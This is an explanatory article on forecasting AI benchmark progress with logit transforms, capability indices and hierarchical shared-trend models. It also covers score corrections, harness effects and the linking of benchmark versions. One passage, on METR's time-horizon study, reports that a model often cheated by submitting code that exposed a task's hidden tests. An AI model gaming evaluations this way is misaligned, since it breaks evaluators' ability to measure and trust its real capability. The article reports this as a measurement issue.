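# Forecasting AI benchmark progress with shared-trend and hierarchical models

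## Why benchmarks are forecast together

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right, so it lies between 0% and 100%. For example, GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs that a model has to fix. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and forecasters use past scores to estimate how well models will do in a year or two. They mostly forecast the frontier, which is the best score any released model has reached by a given date.

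Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a forecaster can estimate one common trend of progress from all of them and let scores in each domain, such as mathematics, coding or vision, follow that trend at their own rate. Extrapolating a single benchmark's frontier scores works poorly, because a benchmark stays useful for only a few years and for much of that time its scores carry little information about future scores.

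### From the S-curve to the logit

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, distinguishes three situations. A model far too weak for a benchmark scores no better than guessing, which means 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and about 0% on open-ended questions. For a model in the middle range, the score rises at a steady rate with ability. A model far too strong scores close to 100%, and further ability doesn't raise its score. So if the ability of the best models climbs steadily from year to year, the frontier score follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts flat, rises steeply and flattens out again.

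Straight lines are easier to extrapolate than S-curves, so forecasters convert scores to logits. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 10% has one right answer for every nine wrong ones, so its logit is ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and 90% has a logit of about +2.2.

Suppose a frontier passes through those three scores at yearly intervals. The raw score rises 40 points a year, so a straight line through the scores gives an impossible 130% for the following year. The logit rises 2.2 a year, so a straight line through the logits gives +4.4 for that year, which converts back to 98.8%. The same line gives −4.4, or 1.2%, for the year before the 10% score. The five scores of 1.2%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 98.8% form an S-curve, while their logits lie on a straight line.

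Two numbers now describe a benchmark. Its difficulty, D_b, is the ability at which the expected score is 50%. Its slope, α_b, is how many logits the score gains when ability rises by one unit. If all the questions are about equally hard, models start solving most of them at about the same time, and the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy questions with very hard ones has a shallow slope and separates weak models from strong ones over a wider range of ability.

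### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a 2019 suite of language-understanding tests, within eighteen months of its release. According to the same paper, the easiest questions stop separating models first, since every new model gets them right, and the share of questions that still separate models shrinks as the benchmark ages.

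*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the score gap between the first and fifth models on 60 text benchmarks with the statistical noise in the scores, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count is probably somewhat high for forecasting purposes, because the index measures how tightly the top models cluster and so includes benchmarks on which their scores are close together but well below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it.

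The series that remain are very short. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tracked the running best score on five benchmarks, with seven to ten scores for each. He fitted a logistic curve (the symmetrical S described above), a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line to every series, and compared them on a criterion that trades closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The logistic curve did best on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The straight line did best on GSM8K and MATH. The Gompertz curve did best on HumanEval, a coding test, but with a ceiling of 104%, higher than any possible score. For MMLU, the three shapes were within little more than one point of each other on the criterion, so seven scores were not enough to settle whether the curve bends at all.

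More data points help less if they all come from the flat beginning of the curve. Suppose the best score on a 100-question benchmark rose from 1% to 3% in six months. In logits, that is a rise from −4.6 to −3.5, or 2.2 a year. If that rate continues, the score will reach 50% about nineteen months later. If the first model had got one more question right by luck, the rise would be from 2% to 3%, or 0.8 logits a year, and the wait would be a little over four years, which is more than two and a half years longer.

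*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) showed that this problem is general. Early data contain much information about growth but almost none about when it will slow, and early fits tend to place the turning point close to the time of the forecast, whenever that is. The paper also constructs a family of curves that coincide until they near their ceilings, so even unlimited noise-free data from the early part could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Unlike most people who fit S-curves, benchmark forecasters know roughly where the ceiling is. In the example of the 100 questions, though, the forecast swung even with a known ceiling, because at such low scores a single answer changes the estimated rate.

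It therefore helps to know the growth rate from another source. Sandberg and colleagues tested this by drawing five noisy points, 500 times over, from the part of a known curve before its turning point. Their estimates of the curve's ceiling, whose true value was 1, averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. Knowing the rate reduced the bias, although the standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19. Other benchmarks are one source of information about the rate.

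Earlier forecasters often fitted a separate S-curve to each benchmark's scores, plotted against release date or training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared two direct methods of this kind with four indirect ones. Like shared-trend models, the indirect methods first extrapolate a general measure of ability and then convert it into a benchmark score.

### A table with most of its cells empty

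A joint forecast starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are usually empty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about 19% of the table. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that 23.3% of the cells were filled in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The gaps are not random, because popular models have scores on popular benchmarks and evaluators seldom run old models on new tests. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, 77% of the models have a score on MMLU and 21% have one on the newer SWE-bench Verified.

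A few rows from Epoch AI's data show how the scores in such a table are still related. The OTIS Mock AIME consists of competition mathematics problems, and FrontierMath consists of much harder problems, up to research level.

| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
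| o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

None of these models has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, but we can compare the two benchmarks through the mock AIME, the column between them. If we assume for now that all three benchmarks have the same slope, GPT-4's logits of +2.4 on GSM8K and −4.6 on the mock AIME imply that the mock AIME is 7.0 logits harder. The scores of o1-mini indicate that FrontierMath is another 4.5 logits harder than the mock AIME, so FrontierMath is about 11.5 logits harder than GSM8K.

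GPT-5's row gives 3.3 for the second step, while o1-mini's gave 4.5. The difference probably comes partly from assuming equal slopes and partly from o1-mini's score of 1%, which is so low that a few more or fewer correct answers would change the logit a lot. A full model uses all the overlapping rows at once and estimates the slopes along with the difficulties.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a large scale. It gives each model a single ability score, which Epoch AI estimates jointly from many benchmarks, each with its own S-curve. In September 2026 the index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores because their estimates would be too uncertain. Links to the newest benchmarks are also weak. Ho and colleagues point out that few models do well on these, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve and the fit probably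 overstates the benchmarks' difficulty.

### Three invented benchmarks

Linking benchmarks in this way helps a forecaster only if their scores rise together, and so far they largely have. Krakauer found that among eight benchmarks with enough models in common, every pairwise correlation was positive, with a mean of 0.82. He notes that part of this correlation reflects when the models were released, since later models tend to score higher than early ones on every benchmark. This inflates the evidence for a general intelligence in machines, which was his subject, but it is less of a problem for forecasting, where the aim is to estimate improvement over time.

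Suppose a forecaster follows one benchmark each in mathematics, coding and vision, with frontier scores today of 20%, 50% and 10%. The shared trend, g(t), is the part of progress over time common to all the benchmarks in the model. Its units are arbitrary, so let it rise by 1 a year. The domain loading, λ_d, is how much ability in domain d changes when the shared trend changes by one unit. Let it be 1.5 in mathematics, 1.0 in coding and 0.5 in vision. With a slope of 2 on every benchmark, the forecast for next year follows by multiplication.

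| | Mathematics | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score today | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Logit today | −1.4 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Gain in a year (slope × loading × 1) | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Logit in a year | +1.6 | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| Forecast score | 83% | 88% | 23% |

A year later, the vision score is 40%. Its logit is −0.4, which is 0.8 above the forecast, or 0.4 units of ability at a slope of 2. If other vision benchmarks have also exceeded their forecasts by a similar amount, the forecaster attributes the excess to a domain deviation, u_d(t), which is progress in a domain that the shared trend does not account for. If only this benchmark exceeded its forecast, the cause is more likely something peculiar to it.

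The slope of 2 for the vision benchmark also has to be estimated. Suppose the benchmark is new and has only two scores, which on their own suggest a slope of 4, while the average slope over many benchmarks is 2. A slope of 4 would give a forecast of 45%, and a slope of 2 gives 23%. Partial pooling estimates each benchmark's parameters as a compromise between its own data and the distribution of parameters over all benchmarks. With two scores, the benchmark's own data might get a quarter of the weight, for a slope of 2.5 and a forecast of 28%. As scores accumulate, the benchmark's own data get more weight, and the estimates for a benchmark with a long record depend very little on the other benchmarks. Statisticians call a model hierarchical when it has these two layers, the individual benchmarks and the distribution their parameters come from.

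The forecaster estimates the trend's rate of 1 a year from a stretch of past data called the calibration window (unrelated to whether stated probabilities are well calibrated). If the last two years give a rate of 1.0 and the last four give 0.7, using the longer window lowers the mathematics forecast from 83% to 67%. Half-life weighting favours recent data more gradually, by halving each observation's weight with every fixed period of age. With a half-life of one year, a score from two years ago counts a quarter as much as one from today.

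### Uneven domains and changing rates

The forecasts in the example assume that each domain keeps its relation to the shared trend, which may not hold. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability implied, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They take this as weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different things. A forecast of the frontier hides some of this effect because it uses the best model in each domain. But if every leading developer shifted its effort from vision to coding, progress on vision would stall while the shared trend kept rising.

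Some modellers have already replaced the single scale with several. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a forum post, divides ability into four axes. By its estimates, models have passed every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead in fluid intelligence.

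The forecaster's other main risk is that the past rate of progress may not continue. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the OTIS Mock AIME rose from 1% in March 2023 to 10% in July 2024. A straight line in logits through those two scores gives about 18% for December 2024. The actual score that month was 73%, from o1, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A date at which the rate or level of a trend changes is called a break. This break affected the pooled trend much less. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to frontier ability as of September 2024, a date they chose as close to the worst possible, would have slightly underestimated ability over the following year. This suggests that the new models improved more at mathematics than in general ability. If so, the episode combined both risks.

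A forecaster cannot rule out another break, but can use backtests to measure how much error earlier breaks would have caused. A backtest is a forecast made only with data available at a past date and scored on what came later. Backtests also measure the coverage of prediction intervals, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, which can be compared with the stated share. If 80% intervals contain only half of the outcomes, they are too narrow, even if the central forecasts are accurate.

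## Defining the forecast and preparing the scores

A forecaster first has to define exactly which number is being forecast, because a backtest needs an outcome that someone can look up. "The best FrontierMath score in mid-2026" is too vague because it doesn't specify a version of the benchmark. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the first version (v1) with a corrected one (v2). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of v2. A forecast of at least 60% would therefore have been right on v2 but wrong on v1, where faulty problems kept even a perfect model below 60%.

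In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a score as the joint result of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget, the marking procedure and the date. The forecaster has to fix all of these except the model, and state whether the forecast is for the best released model or a typical one.

A complete definition might be the highest score that any publicly released model has reached by 31 December 2026 on the private problems of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v2, in Epoch AI's own tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can run Python code and use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem, and it has to submit an answer after 660,000. The private set excludes ten problems that Epoch AI has published.

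### Floors and ceilings

The logit assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but on many benchmarks the usable range is narrower. Guessing raises the bottom of the range on multiple-choice tests, and a wrong answer key lowers the top by costing a model marks for right answers. Forecasters correct for both by stretching the usable range to fill the whole scale:

p = (s − f) / (c − f)

Here s is the published score, f is the floor (the score from guessing) and c is the ceiling (the highest score a perfect model could get). The forecaster then takes the logit of p rather than of s.

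Epoch AI makes this correction before fitting the ECI, and FrontierMath v1 needed an unusually large one. The problems have open-ended answers, so the floor is about zero. Epoch AI found error rates of 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4, which put the ceilings at 57% and 60%. If the best score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 28.5% to 50%, dividing by 0.57 would turn those scores into 50% and 88%. In logits, the published scores would rise by 0.9 (from −0.9 to 0.0) and the corrected scores by 2.0 (from 0.0 to 2.0), so the correction would more than double the measured progress as well as raise the level.

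This correction assumes that models get no credit for faulty problems, which is only roughly true, since a model can make the same mistake as the answer key. The forecaster also has to know the error rate. In May 2026, a month before v2 came out, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. With a ceiling of 67%, the published score of 50% becomes 75% instead of 88%, and its logit is 1.1 instead of 2.0. Small errors in the ceiling matter most for scores close to it, so scores on a repaired benchmark are better than corrected scores on a faulty one.

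Some scores still have no logit. A weak model may score below the 25% floor of a four-option test by bad luck, and the formula then gives a negative number. Ho and colleagues avoid this by fitting the S-curve to the scores directly. On open-ended tests, a forecaster who prefers logits can add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers, so that 0 out of 100 gives −5.3 instead of minus infinity.

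### Which models count as the frontier

A forecaster can fit the trend to the models that set a record on release, to all named releases, or to the best score achieved by each day. Ho and colleagues used the record-setting models and estimated that frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

Which models set records depends partly on chance. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, OpenAI's o3 holds the record at 147.1 until o3-pro scores 147.5 two months later, but o3-pro's 90% interval, 146.0 to 151.3, includes o3's score. Records can also change later. An earlier edition of the table had Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, while the later one has GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the scores jointly, so new results shift the estimates for old models. Joint fitting also lets later information leak into earlier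 scores, which a backtest has to prevent.

Because a record is the highest of several noisy estimates, it tends to be too high. Suppose several models have the same true ability and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 ECI points, which is typical of recent leading models. The best of two such estimates is on average 0.8 points too high, and the best of ten is 2.3 points too high. If the number of competing models stays the same, this bias raises the level of the trend but not its slope. If that number grows from two to ten within a year, the frontier appears to gain 1.5 points without any real progress. That is about a tenth of the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. The bias can be larger on a single benchmark, where scores are noisier.

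Fitting only the records also ignores the time since the last one. Suppose records of 100, 107 and 114 come at half-year intervals and a year then passes without another. A line through the three records rises by 14 points a year. A line through the daily best scores over the whole two years rises by 9.2, because it includes the year of standstill. But daily scores repeat each record hundreds of times, so a standard regression treats a handful of models as hundreds of independent observations and gives intervals that are much too narrow.

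Using all named releases avoids selecting on the score, but it measures the trend in the average release rather than the frontier. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, has an ECI of 143.6, 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released twelve days earlier. If the share of small models grows, the average release improves more slowly than the frontier. To forecast the frontier, it's probably best to fit the records and check the slope against the daily best scores. A large difference between the two slopes usually means there was a recent pause or a burst of releases.

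### Effort settings, re-tests and coverage

Many models now have effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and across the companies that host it. It combines scores only when the model name and release date match, so versions of GPT-4o released on different days remain separate. Taking the highest score suits a forecast of models' best performance, but it gives newer models more chances at a high score, because older models such as GPT-4 had no effort settings.

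Ho and colleagues also left out systems with software built for one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified. These systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks, and their one good result would inflate the estimate of their general ability.

If an evaluator improves the test setup and re-runs only the newest models, their scores rise while older models' scores stay the same, which makes the trend misleadingly steep. This could realistically happen because Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models. A forecaster can either accept a new setup only when the evaluator has also re-run some older models with it, or treat its results as a separate benchmark.

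A coverage rule sets the minimum number of scores a model needs to be included in the fit. The ECI, for example, requires four. When Ho and colleagues relaxed a similar requirement, most estimates barely changed, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates.

The forecaster should choose the threshold before seeing the scores. If the forecaster waives it for a new model with three very high scores but not for a mediocre model with three scores, the trend will be too steep. Developers may also publish their best results first. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad.

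Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting or of training aimed at particular benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress at the rate they estimated, and the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of benchmarks had a moderate effect on the slope. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

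### How much the test setup can matter

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and its score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for the model on the same private games. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

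The 62.7% came from the highest effort setting and the 99.9% from a lower one. At the highest setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. That gap of 3.7 logits is larger than the 3.0 logits mathematics gained in a year in the example of the three invented benchmarks. The adapter also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000, so a larger budget doesn't explain its better score.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI benefits from reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

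A forecast can use scores from either harness, as long as it doesn't mix them. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 9.4 logits, but the gain is 3.0 when both models use the Standard harness.

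The marking rule can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models on long software tasks, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests, and the result depended on how METR counted these attempts.

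| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans 4.6 doublings. Ho and colleagues' trend has one doubling about every five months, so the marking rule alone can shift the model by almost two years of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. ECI scores are consistent with this, at 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. A forecaster who includes the 11.3-hour figure should therefore give it little weight and apply the same rule to every other model.

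### Linking benchmark versions

A new version of a benchmark creates the same problem for a whole series of scores. If the corrected FrontierMath problems are about as hard as the sound ones, a model that scored 50% on v1 will score about 88% on v2. A forecaster who appended the v2 scores to the v1 series would mistake the difference for 2.0 logits of progress.

Epoch AI enters the two versions in the ECI as separate benchmarks. When a model has scores on both, Epoch AI uses only the v2 score, so the fit connects the versions through models' scores on other benchmarks. This gives up a direct comparison between the versions but avoids counting nearly the same questions twice. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit.

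Costa examined how well the public record supports links of this kind. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, and logs releases, results, corrections and changes of method as separate dated events. Costa first checked which measurements existed for the same systems, and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. This gap is serious for forecasts based on compute but matters less for a trend over release dates.

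Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme, so errors in its tasks or methods could affect most of the record. That share partly reflects Costa's choice of systems, which was originally made for a study of compute and capability. The ECI draws on a much wider range of sources.

To compare two versions of a benchmark, Costa put the scores on a suitable scale and fitted a line, new = α + β × old, to the systems with scores on both. If β is 1, the new version only shifts the scores up or down, and a constant correction is enough. For seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, β was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. One doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.21 doublings on the new one. If a forecaster joined the two series with only a constant correction, progress would seem to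 speed up by about a fifth at the changeover, even if models kept improving at the same rate.

The answer can also depend on the scale. For six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, β was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in raw percentages. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options, so Costa treats this comparison as a stress test and doesn't claim that the two benchmarks measure the same thing.

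With so few shared systems, both comparisons could reliably detect a departure from 1 only if it was about 25% or larger. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared systems if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Evaluators can provide these systems by re-running older models on each new version, preferably models from across the range of old scores. Costa demands that forecasters link versions instead of concatenating them, state the linking function they used, and test their forecasts on data from after the measurement changed.

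## Writing the model: one trend, different loadings

Once the scores are comparable, the forecaster needs an equation that connects them to ability and another that connects ability to time. Epoch AI's equation covers the step from ability to scores:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b and α_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It is the inverse of the logit, so a model's score in logits is the benchmark's slope times the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty.

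### Fitting the equation

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to their 1,324 scores by regularised least squares. They had 255 parameters to estimate (an ability for each of 179 models, plus a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks), so there were about five scores per parameter. The fitting procedure starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for large values, which takes a few seconds. The penalty is the regularisation, and it prevents extreme estimates for models or benchmarks with few scores.

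The penalty is light. For an earlier version of the ECI, fitted in much the same way, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty as 0.1 times the sum of all the squared parameters, divided by the number of free parameters. In a table the size of Ho and colleagues', GPT-5's ability of 2.65 would add about as much to the total as missing one score by five percentage points.

Least squares on the scores penalizes a two-point miss equally everywhere on the curve. But a rise from 3% to 5% is 0.53 logits, while a rise from 50% to 52% is only 0.08. Scores near the floor or ceiling therefore add little to the fit's estimate of ability.

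Epoch AI has since moved the ECI to a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a range of plausible values for every parameter instead of a single best one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the equation is the same, but the fit now also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and s_b is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%, then

standard deviation = 2 · s_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

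Suppose s_b is 5 percentage points. At an expected score of 5%, the standard deviation is only 2.2 points, but each point corresponds to a larger change in logits there. The noise is about 0.46 logits at 5% and 0.20 at 50%, so a forecaster who fits straight lines to logits should give the 5% score about a fifth of the weight of the 50% score.

### From ability to scores

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08 per point, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. If the frontier stands at 140 today and rises by 15 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 Epoch AI has measured, the logit score rises by 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 a year on WeirdML and by 0.21 × 15 = 3.15 a year on ARC-AGI.

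| Date | Frontier ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 125 | 16% | 1% |
| Today | 140 | 39% | 24% |
| In a year | 155 | 68% | 88% |
| In two years | 170 | 88% | 99% |

Today's ARC-AGI score, for instance, is σ(0.21 × (140 − 145.4)) = σ(−1.13), or 24%. Epoch AI's table has 25%, probably because it uses an unrounded slope. The two benchmarks are equally difficult by definition, but ARC-AGI goes from nearly useless to nearly saturated while WeirdML is still in its middle range.

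Going from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.8 logits on any benchmark. That takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, or 2.3 years at this rate, and about 13 points on ARC-AGI, or 0.9 years. Errors in the trend also change the forecast more on steep benchmarks. If the frontier gains only 10 points in the coming year, the WeirdML score will be 59% instead of 68%, and the ARC-AGI score 72% instead of 88%.

The curve gives an expected score, and models scatter around it. In an edition of Epoch AI's ECI data with 147 models, eight had index values between 139.5 and 141. Their scores on the OTIS Mock AIME ranged from 60% for Claude Opus 4 to 78% for Grok-3 mini, a spread of 0.9 logits. The best of several models with similar general ability will usually score above the curve. A forecaster predicting the record score on a benchmark therefore has to add an allowance to the curve's value, and can estimate that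 allowance from past records.

### Adding time

Epoch AI's equation contains no dates. Ho and colleagues first estimated the models' abilities, then fitted a line through those of the record-setting models. Their roughly linear trend is more convincing because nothing in the first step favoured a straight line.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used a related approach in their 2024 work on observational scaling laws. As Ho and colleagues summarise it, Ruan's team reduced language models' benchmark scores to a few principal components (weighted combinations of the scores) that explained much of the variation between models. Within certain model families, these components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To predict scores at a future date from this relationship, a forecaster also has to predict how much compute developers will use and how efficiently new model families will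 turn it into ability.

A line fitted to one overall ability gives all domains the same trend. To let domains differ, the forecaster replaces C_m with an ability that depends on the domain d and the date t:

ability in domain d = λ_d · g(t) + u_d(t)

logit score on benchmark b = α_b · (λ_d · g(t) + u_d(t) − D_b)

The invented vision benchmark from the opening section has a slope of 2 and a loading of 0.5. If g is 0 today, its current score of 10% implies a difficulty of 1.1. If g is 1 a year later, adding the deviation of 0.4 gives a logit of 2 × (0.5 + 0.4 − 1.1) = −0.4, which corresponds to the actual score of 40%.

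Models released on the same day can differ in ability, so if the forecaster fits the equation to all models instead of just the frontier, each model needs its own term for its distance from the trend. This term also separates two kinds of correlation. Models that are good at mathematics for their release date may tend to be good at coding too, and scores in both domains may rise over the years. Only the rise over the years belongs to g(t). *One Capability or Many?* (2026) separates the two by regressing each benchmark's scores on release date and running a factor analysis on the residuals.

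Demographers have long forecast death rates with an equation of nearly the same form, which Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter introduced in 1992:

ln(death rate at age x in year t) = a_x + b_x · k_t + error

Here a_x is the average log death rate at age x, k_t is the general level of mortality in year t, and b_x measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to that level. In the benchmark model, k_t corresponds to g(t), b_x to the product α_b · λ_d, and a_x to −α_b · D_b. If k_t falls by 2 a year, and b_x is 0.02 for ten-year-olds and 0.005 for eighty-year-olds, death rates fall by 3.9% a year at age ten and by 1.0% at age eighty.

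To fit the model, a demographer takes the logarithms of the death rates and subtracts each age's average. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then finds the series k_t and the responses b_x that best reproduce the table. In most populations k_t has changed at a fairly constant rate, so it is easy to extrapolate.

Benchmark forecasters can't copy this procedure directly because the standard decomposition needs a full table. Statistical offices publish a death rate for every age in every year, but most cells in a benchmark table are empty, so the forecaster has to fit the equation to only the scores that exist. Benchmarks also stop being informative once they saturate, whereas an eighty-year-old's risk of dying remains measurable as mortality falls. The forecaster therefore has to keep estimating slopes and difficulties for new benchmarks.

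### Fixing the scale and the origin

Many sets of parameters give the same predicted scores. The predictions don't change if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope. Statisticians say that the origin and scale are not identified, so the forecaster has to fix both by convention.

Ho and colleagues did this with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. The current ECI fit instead makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one. Epoch AI then rescales the results linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models therefore have no uncertainty on the ECI scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

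The choice of units doesn't affect the forecasts. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. Their trend of 0.55 units a year becomes about 13 ECI points a year, and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 per ECI point becomes about 5 per unit. In either set of units, the ARC-AGI score rises by about 2.8 logits a year. Epoch AI reports that, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

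The shared trend also needs conventions, because doubling g(t) and halving every loading leaves the scores unchanged. A simple choice is to set g to 0 today and make the loadings average 1. A domain with a loading of 1.5 then moves 1.5 times as much as the average domain.

A harder problem arises between the loadings and the slopes. If there are no domain deviations, the equation reduces to

logit score = (α_b · λ_d) · g(t) − α_b · D_b

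The data determine only the product α_b · λ_d. In the invented example, the mathematics benchmark gained 3 logits a year. A slope of 2 and a loading of 1.5 fit this gain, but so do a slope of 3 and a loading of 1, if the forecaster adjusts the difficulty to match. Adding more mathematics benchmarks doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the forecaster can multiply all their slopes by the same number and divide the loading by it. Adding deviations resolves it only with a further assumption, for example that deviations are about equally large in every domain.

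The forecast for an existing benchmark depends only on the product of its slope and its domain's loading, so this ambiguity doesn't affect it. The ambiguity does affect claims such as "mathematics is progressing faster than coding". The forecaster can give the loading a definite meaning by requiring the slopes to have the same average in every domain. The loading then measures how fast a typical benchmark in that domain gains logits. That rate depends partly on how test designers mix easy and hard questions.

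Epoch AI's domain-specific indices lack such a convention. To calculate a Math ECI, Epoch AI keeps the slopes and difficulties from the general fit and re-estimates each model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. Suppose general ability rises by 15 points a year, while scores rise by 3 logits a year on mathematics benchmarks and 1.5 on coding benchmarks. The general fit gives these benchmarks slopes of 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Dividing each gain by its slope gives 15 points a year in both domains, although mathematics scores rise twice as fast in logits.

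Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on these scales too, so both domains show the same 20-point gain between the two models. It therefore warns against using the domain indices to compare long-term progress. The indices can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or a model that is unusually good at mathematics. For example, a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. In terms of the shared-trend equation, the indices can show a domain deviation but not a difference in loadings.

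Deviations can also be confused with the trend. If g rises by 1 a year and the mathematics deviation rises by 0.3 a year, adding 0.3 to the mathematics loading and removing the deviation would fit equally well. If every domain deviates upward together, the rise belongs in g. To prevent this confusion, each domain's deviations should have no long-run slope, and the deviations should average zero across domains at every date.

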